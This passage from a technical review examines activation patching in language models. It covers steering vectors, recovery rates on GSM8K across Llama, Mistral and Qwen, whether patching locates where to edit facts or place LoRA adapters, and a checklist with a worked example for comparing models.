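Steering methods that rely on a few important heads or layers also vary widely in effect between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested two of these methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Both try to replace the worked examples in a prompt with an internal vector. The function vector method, in the paper's version, adds the average outputs of selected attention heads to the residual stream. The task vector method replaces the residual stream at one layer with a state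 from a prompt that contains examples, which makes it close to a full-state patch at one position.

The experiments covered 11 tasks, such as naming capitals and translating words, and compared each steered model's accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the five-example accuracy.

| | At least 50% | At least 90% |
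|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

The search for the best settings tried eight numbers of heads and eight strengths at every layer, which gives up to 2,048 settings for a model with 32 layers. Choosing the best of so many inflates the score, but almost half of the combinations still fell short of 90%.

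In Mistral-7B v0.3, a function vector for capital cities had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. So the method's assumption that a few heads carry the task fails here. Full-state patches may still work in Mistral, because they restore the combined output of all earlier heads.

Da Silva and colleagues found no clear pattern linking success to the number of layers, heads or key-value heads, vocabulary size, model width, attention type, activation function or context length. The one exception they name is Gemma-2-9B, where the logit lens gave a single token a probability of nearly 1 even in early layers. They mention that Google trained this model to imitate a larger one. Its design could also explain this, because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end. Paulo and colleagues found that in Mamba models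 with this feature, lenses applied to early layers return the input token.

Training alone can change how well function vectors and task vectors steer a model. On average, function vectors worked better in models trained further after pretraining than in their base versions, while task vectors worked worse. Each pair has the same architecture, so a difference in steering between two models isn't evidence that their architectures differ.

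### How different are the three GSM8K models?

The configuration files that the developers publish allow a direct check of the designs behind the 72%, 5% and 0% recovery rates.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B v0.2 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 | 4,096 | 3,584 |
| MLP hidden size | 14,336 | 14,336 | 18,944 |
| Attention heads per layer | 32 | 32 | 28 |
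| Key-value heads per layer | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Biases for queries, keys and values | No | No | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 128,256 | 32,000 | 152,064 |
| Recovery rate | 72% | 5% | 0% |

Llama and Mistral have the same layer design, down to the size of each part. Apart from the vocabulary, the main difference is a constant in the formula that encodes token positions. Yet their recovery rates differ by 67 percentage points. Since their layers have the same design, the gap must come from the tokenizer, the training, that constant or the way Han and colleagues applied the patch.

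A feature that all Qwen models share can't be enough to make patching fail, because single-layer patches worked well on Qwen2.5-14B in the typo experiment, and that model has the same basic design as the 7B model, including the biases. Qwen's layers differ from Llama's, though, so architecture could in principle contribute to the 7B model's zero result.

The effects of reused keys and values, recurrent states and expert routing are architectural, because they follow from how those models compute. The shift of computation from the MLP to attention is also architectural, though the only evidence for it comes from Smithline and Mascioli's one-layer models. Qwen's reliance on early attention for facts, the differences in number comparison and the uneven success of steering have so far been established only as differences between model families or individual models. To show that any of these three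 comes from the architecture, researchers would have to train the designs they are comparing with the same tokenizer, data and methods, and repeat the training with several random seeds to see how much models of the same design differ.

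## What can a recovery rate tell someone who wants to diagnose or repair a model?

Someone who wants to fix a failing model needs to know what they can conclude from its recovery rate, and whether the rate helps them choose where to intervene. They may not care whether the rate comes from the model's architecture or its training.

### What high and low recovery establish

High recovery shows that restoring the patched states is enough to bring back the right answer on the tested inputs. It doesn't show that the error began at the patched layer, because those states depend on what every earlier layer computed. Low recovery shows only that this patch at these positions wasn't enough. The patched state may still be necessary, and a patch that also covered another position or component might have worked.

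*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied cases where Gemma-2-2b and a Llama model retracted an answer in the second turn of a conversation. The researchers chose four attention heads in Gemma and five in Llama in advance, then replaced their outputs with those from a one-turn version of the prompt. This undid 75% of the retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama. Patching random sets of the same number of heads undid at most 3.4%. When the models had not retracted an answer, patching the chosen heads left it unchanged at least 99% of the time.

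Given these good controls, the Gemma result is strong evidence that restoring those four heads is enough for most such items. Llama missed the researchers' preset 50% threshold, but that doesn't show that its retractions are distributed across many heads. Patching just two of its five heads recovered 46%, and patching the other three recovered nothing, so the remaining cases might depend on a single head that the researchers didn't patch.

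The strongest layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. When *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced how a model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the strongest layer was 16 for one sentence, 12 for another and 20 for a third. A developer who retrained layer 16 based on the first sentence would have been four layers away from the strongest layer for each of the other two.

The layer with the highest recovery may not be the one whose weights training changed to produce the ability. *Weight Patching* compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B on an instruction to answer in capital letters. Copying activations from the tuned model into the base model pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, whereas copying weights pointed to MLP neurons in the early layers. Ablating the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them brought back little of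 it, much less than restoring the neurons did.

The study concludes that the heads gather a signal that the neurons produce. Activation patching can still help find the neurons. The researchers traced each of the 20 highest-ranked heads back to the neurons that feed it, and on average weight patching had also found about a third of those neurons.

### Does patching show where to edit a fact?

Meng and colleagues used patching to choose which layers to change with ROME, their method for editing facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this choice fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already got right. At each of nine layers, they measured how fully patching restored the fact and how well ROME could replace it with a false one.

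The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the patching result raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits tended to work slightly worse on facts that patching restored better (a correlation of −0.13).

These figures are weaker evidence against patching than they seem, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so patching had very little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact, where the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Patching still explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. It helped most when the editing task copied the patching experiment by adding noise to the subject's name and training the model to give the true answer anyway.

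Many layers could store a given fact, and an edit at one layer might override what the others contribute. If so, patching locates where information travels during a run, which isn't necessarily where a change to the weights works best.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) optimised edits at 16 attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness, then did the same at 16 random heads. Edits to the random heads often worked just as well, so a successful edit doesn't confirm that the experimenter found the part of the model responsible for the behaviour.

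*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied questions whose answers change over time. It fitted one fixed correction per model and added it at different layers. In all four models, the correction worked at least as well at an early layer where patching had almost no effect as at the chosen patching layer. In Mistral, it worked on 45.1% of new cases at the early layer and 32.4% at the patching layer. Across layers, the correction worked less well where patching had more effect, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.98.

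The best locations for patching and editing sometimes match more closely. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked words in any order. In both kinds, patching and editing worked best in early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject's name. The best layers for patching and editing overlapped but did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose where to edit by testing the edits.

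*Steerable but Not Decodable* also found that the best layers for patching overlapped with the best layers for adding a function vector, for example layers 14 to 22 in Mistral. Some of that overlap probably comes from the experiment's design, since its clean and corrupted runs differed in the function vector they received.

One reason for the mixed results may be that layers with similar patching results affect the answer in different ways, which a map of important layers doesn't show. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined models that put the wrong sign on answers to maths problems. Some layers always pushed towards the same sign, and subtracting that push changed the answer. Other layers amplified whichever sign the model had already chosen, and the same subtraction had little effect on them.

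### Adapters placed at different depths

Editing a fact is a narrow kind of repair. Labiosa and colleagues tested whether patching helps to place an adapter, a small set of new weights that developers train while the original model stays frozen. They used a common design called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two narrow matrices to an existing weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

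Here $r$ is the width of the narrow matrices and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. With $r = 4$, an adapter for one of Llama-3-8B's 4,096 × 4,096 query matrices has 32,768 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

They adapted the attention blocks in four or five neighbouring layers at a time and trained on noisy GSM8K problems with correct solutions as targets. Then they tested each adapter on 500 problems with six kinds of noise. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with the model without an adapter, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. Layers are numbered from 0.

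| Adapted layers | Phi-3.5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not trained |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

No placement helped much. When Labiosa and colleagues retrained the adapters, even the sign of Qwen's best result changed, from +0.3 to −0.3.

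They also tested Mistral and Gemma but drew no conclusions from either. Mistral lost between 4.3 and 19.4 points at every window. A lower learning rate raised the result for one window to +0.13, so the training settings had probably caused the damage. Adapters had little effect on Gemma at any depth, and each of its results came from a single seed.

Before the sweep, they predicted that adapters away from the layers flagged by their diagnostics would do less damage. They count the prediction as correct for Qwen and Llama, where the deepest window beat the flagged one by 8.1 and 7.5 points, but as a failure for Phi-3.5, because no window there rose meaningfully above zero. This scoring seems inconsistent, since Qwen's best window was just as close to zero, and Phi's deepest window also beat its worst one, by 5.5 points.

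Labiosa and colleagues conclude that adapters do the most damage when placed in the layers where patching works best. I think their data support a weaker claim.

Two measures based on weights and gradients, not patching, picked Qwen's layers 8 to 11 as the best place for an adapter. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best at layers 1 to 8, where adapters lost only about a point, and the worst window for adapters came later. Llama fits the claim better, because patching worked best at its early layers and adapters at layers 5 to 9 lost 6.4 points. But the retrained adapters lost 12.2 points at layers 10 to 14, which the first sweep had skipped. In all three models, the layers that patching or the other measures picked out were poor places for an adapter, though not always the worst.

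### Cascade disruption

Labiosa and colleagues attribute the damage to cascade disruption. An adapter changes the input to every later layer, on clean problems as well as noisy ones, and so breaks computation that had worked before. They ran the original and adapted models on the same clean problems. The hidden states were identical before the adapted window, began to differ inside it, and stayed different up to the output. Adapting earlier windows caused more total disruption, and accuracy tended to fall more when disruption was greater. The correlations were between −0.43 and −0.66 in four models, but none is statistically significant with only six windows per model.

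Disruption plausibly explains why adapters in the deepest layers do little harm, since few layers come after them. It doesn't explain why adapters in the middle layers do the most harm. Adapters at layers 0 to 4 have the most computation after them, yet in all three models they reduce accuracy much less than adapters in the middle layers.

The training also seems to have harmed the models. Adapting every layer lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8.1 to 14.1 points, which shouldn't happen if the adapters had only learned to cope with typos. The sweep may therefore mainly show where a harmful change does the least harm, and a better training method might work best in other layers.

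On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the pattern almost disappeared. Adapters at layers 10 to 14 lowered Phi-3.5's score by 1.8 points, the only reliable change in either Phi-3.5 or Qwen. Small disturbances may build up over a long worked solution but have little chance to do so in a one-letter answer. Labiosa and colleagues didn't test answers of intermediate length.

Labiosa and colleagues first limited answers to 100 tokens, which also made one adapter look like a repair. Qwen seemed to gain 11.6 points with the adapter at layers 24 to 27, but when the same adapted model had room to finish its solutions, it lost 7.5 points. Newly trained adapters at the same layers produced a gain of 0.3 points, so the details of training mattered about as much as placement.

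### Why a good patch need not lead to a good adapter

A patch inserts the exact clean state for one problem, which the experimenter recorded from a clean run. An adapter has to compute its correction from the noisy input with few trainable weights, and it also affects every other input.

Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, expresses this difference as a bound. Take a base model, a fully fine-tuned version of it, and a patched model, which is the base model with some of the fine-tuned model's states copied in. If an adapter can come within $\varepsilon$ of the patched model's outputs, its expected loss satisfies

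$$R_{\text{adapter}} \le R_{\text{tuned}} + L\,(\delta + \varepsilon).$$

$R$ is the expected loss, $\delta$ is the average distance between the outputs of the patched and fine-tuned models, and $L$ limits how quickly the loss can change with the outputs. A successful patch makes $\delta$ small but gives no information about $\varepsilon$, which depends on what the adapter can compute.

Asiaee tested this on Pythia-410M, which has 408 attention heads and MLP blocks. Patching in the five highest-ranked of these recovered 93% of the benefit of fine-tuning on MMLU, 103% on biomedical questions and 34% on GSM8K. The benefit is the increase in the probability of the reference answer, including the token that ends it. On MMLU, that final token accounted for 89% of the benefit, and the fine-tuned model's accuracy was still at chance. So the patches mostly located where the model had learned to stop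 after its answer, but a user who saw only the 93% might think they had located knowledge.

Asiaee then trained adapters of equal size in different places. On GSM8K, the layers chosen by patching gave the worst average loss of the five placements, 1.310, compared with 1.278 for random layers and 1.227 for an adapter spread over all layers. On the other two tasks, the layers chosen by patching did best, but by less than the variation between seeds. These results may understate the value of patching, because Asiaee chose the layers from the scores of attention heads even though MLP blocks ranked among the most important components.

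Developers who use patching to place adapters probably need to repeat it for each task. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) used path patching, which patches the connections between components, to choose seven of a model's 24 layers for each of four datasets. On average, two datasets shared about four of their seven layers, or 39.5% of all the layers chosen for either. Only layers 0 to 2 were chosen for all four datasets.

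### How to compare two models

A fair comparison uses the same problems, scoring rule and answer limit for both models. It includes only failures that recur when the model runs the corrupted prompt again without a patch. Matching the models' confidence on the clean prompts also helps. Park and Jo did this when they compared patching peaks, because facts that a model predicts confidently tend to give sharper peaks.

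The experimenter can then work through these steps on each model:

| Step | Expected result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Align the positions | Every unchanged word pairs with itself | Words pair with different words, or one model loses far more problems to mismatched lengths |
| Self patch: copy the corrupted run's states into the same run | Nothing changes | Some answers change, so the code or the text generation is unstable |
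| Identity patch: restore every position at every layer | Close to 100% recovery | Many failures remain, so the procedure is faulty |
| Random patch: insert random states of the same size | Close to 0% recovery | Recovery comes close to that of clean states, so almost any disturbance can change the answer |
| Restore the embeddings at all changed positions | 100% recovery | Any failure remains, so the patch missed or misplaced a changed token |
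| Patch one layer at a time | Neighbouring layers give similar results | Isolated layers succeed with no pattern, which suggests luck |
| Patch windows of layers, then several sites together | Recovery rises while the matching random control stays low | Both rise together, so the larger patch may only be more disruptive |
| Report intervals and the count for each layer | The same few layers rescue many of the failures | Each layer rescues only a few failures, and the high total comes from counting success at any layer |

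If the first three steps or the embeddings give a bad result, the experimenter should fix the procedure before interpreting the sweep. A high result from the random control makes the raw recovery rate misleading but doesn't invalidate the experiment. Kadu and colleagues also provide a checklist for reporting the evidence from joint patches.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) shows that choosing a layer on the same failures used to test it can inflate the recovery rate. The study patched AI agents that asked their user a question when they should have acted. In OLMo-3, patching the layer chosen on the training episodes changed 72% of decisions in new episodes. Choosing the best layer on the new episodes would have given 80%.

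The same study shows why each model needs its own layer sweep. In Qwen, patching layer 24 changed 23% of decisions, while patching layers 12 and 20 changed none. In Phi-4, patching any tested layer from 22 to 34 changed every decision. Comparing the two models only at layer 20 would have missed the effect in both.

### A worked comparison

Raw recovery can finally be placed on a scale between the random patch (the floor) and the identity patch (the ceiling):

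$$\text{adjusted recovery} = \frac{\text{raw recovery} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Suppose an experimenter tests 100 failures in each of two models and gets these invented results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recovery | 60% | 30% |
| Random patch (floor) | 45% | 5% |
| Identity patch (ceiling) | 95% | 55% |
| Adjusted recovery | 30% | 50% |

The raw recovery rate is twice as high for model A as for model B. But 45 of A's failures disappear when the experimenter inserts random states, and 5 persist even under the identity patch. Clean states fixed 15 of the remaining 50. In model B, 5 failures disappear with random states and 45 persist under the identity patch, and clean states fixed 25 of the remaining 50. With those two groups of failures excluded, the recovery rate is 30% for A and 50% for B, which reverses the order.

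This calculation assumes that clean states rescue every failure that random states rescue, and no failure that the identity patch can't rescue. Even then, 100 failures per model are barely enough to distinguish A from B. The 95% intervals are 19–44% for A and 37–63% for B, and they would be wider if they included the uncertainty in the floors and ceilings.

B's low ceiling is a bigger problem because the procedure didn't work on 45 of B's failures. If the experimenter fixed the fault and single-layer patches still rescued none of those 45, B's adjusted recovery would be 25 out of 95, or 26%. If they rescued all 45, it would be 70 out of 95, or 74%. The same calculation for A gives a range of only 27% to 36%. B could therefore be slightly harder to patch than A or much easier, and the experimenter can't rank them until the identity patch works on both.

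Adjusting for the floor alone can change a recovery rate substantially. *Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* reported 70% recovery with clean states and 52% with random states. If the random-state rate is the floor and the ceiling is 100%, the adjusted recovery is 38%. Han and colleagues reported neither a floor nor a ceiling, so readers cannot adjust their rates of 72%, 5% and 0% in this way.

### When patching is worth using

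Patching remains useful for finding out how a particular failure works. A patch tests whether changing a state changes the answer, while a probe can only show that the state contains some information. Patching also needs no training. A sweep of 60 failures through 32 layers takes 1,920 patched runs.

For larger searches, attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. As *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) explains, the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas ordinary patching takes a forward pass for every patch. Attribution patching requires a graded score, because a count of right answers has no useful gradient.

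The estimates are best used to choose which patches to run in full. *Weight Patching* used a similar approximation for weights and cut a search through the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B from more than five days to about five seconds, but only 53% of the 1,000 top-ranked neurons matched those from the exact search.

Patching is particularly useful for ruling out explanations. Suppose restoring two reworded tokens after layer 10 brings back the right next token. All other positions still hold their corrupted states, so whatever attention had copied to them by layer 10 can't have caused the failure on its own. In Asiaee's GSM8K experiment, copying in all the fine-tuned attention heads recovered 73.5% of the benefit of fine-tuning, and adding the MLP blocks recovered essentially all of it, so fine-tuning hadn't worked through attention alone.

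The recovery rate is not a good score for ranking models, because it depends on how easily each model's wrong answers change, how well the procedure works on that model and which failures the experimenter chose. It is also a poor guide to repair, since Han and colleagues' repair trial showed a clear difference only between Llama and Mistral. Failure rates are a better basis for choosing a reliable model. To decide where to place an adapter, a researcher should train small adapters at the patched layers, at random layers and in the deepest layers, then test them all on both clean and corrupted problems.
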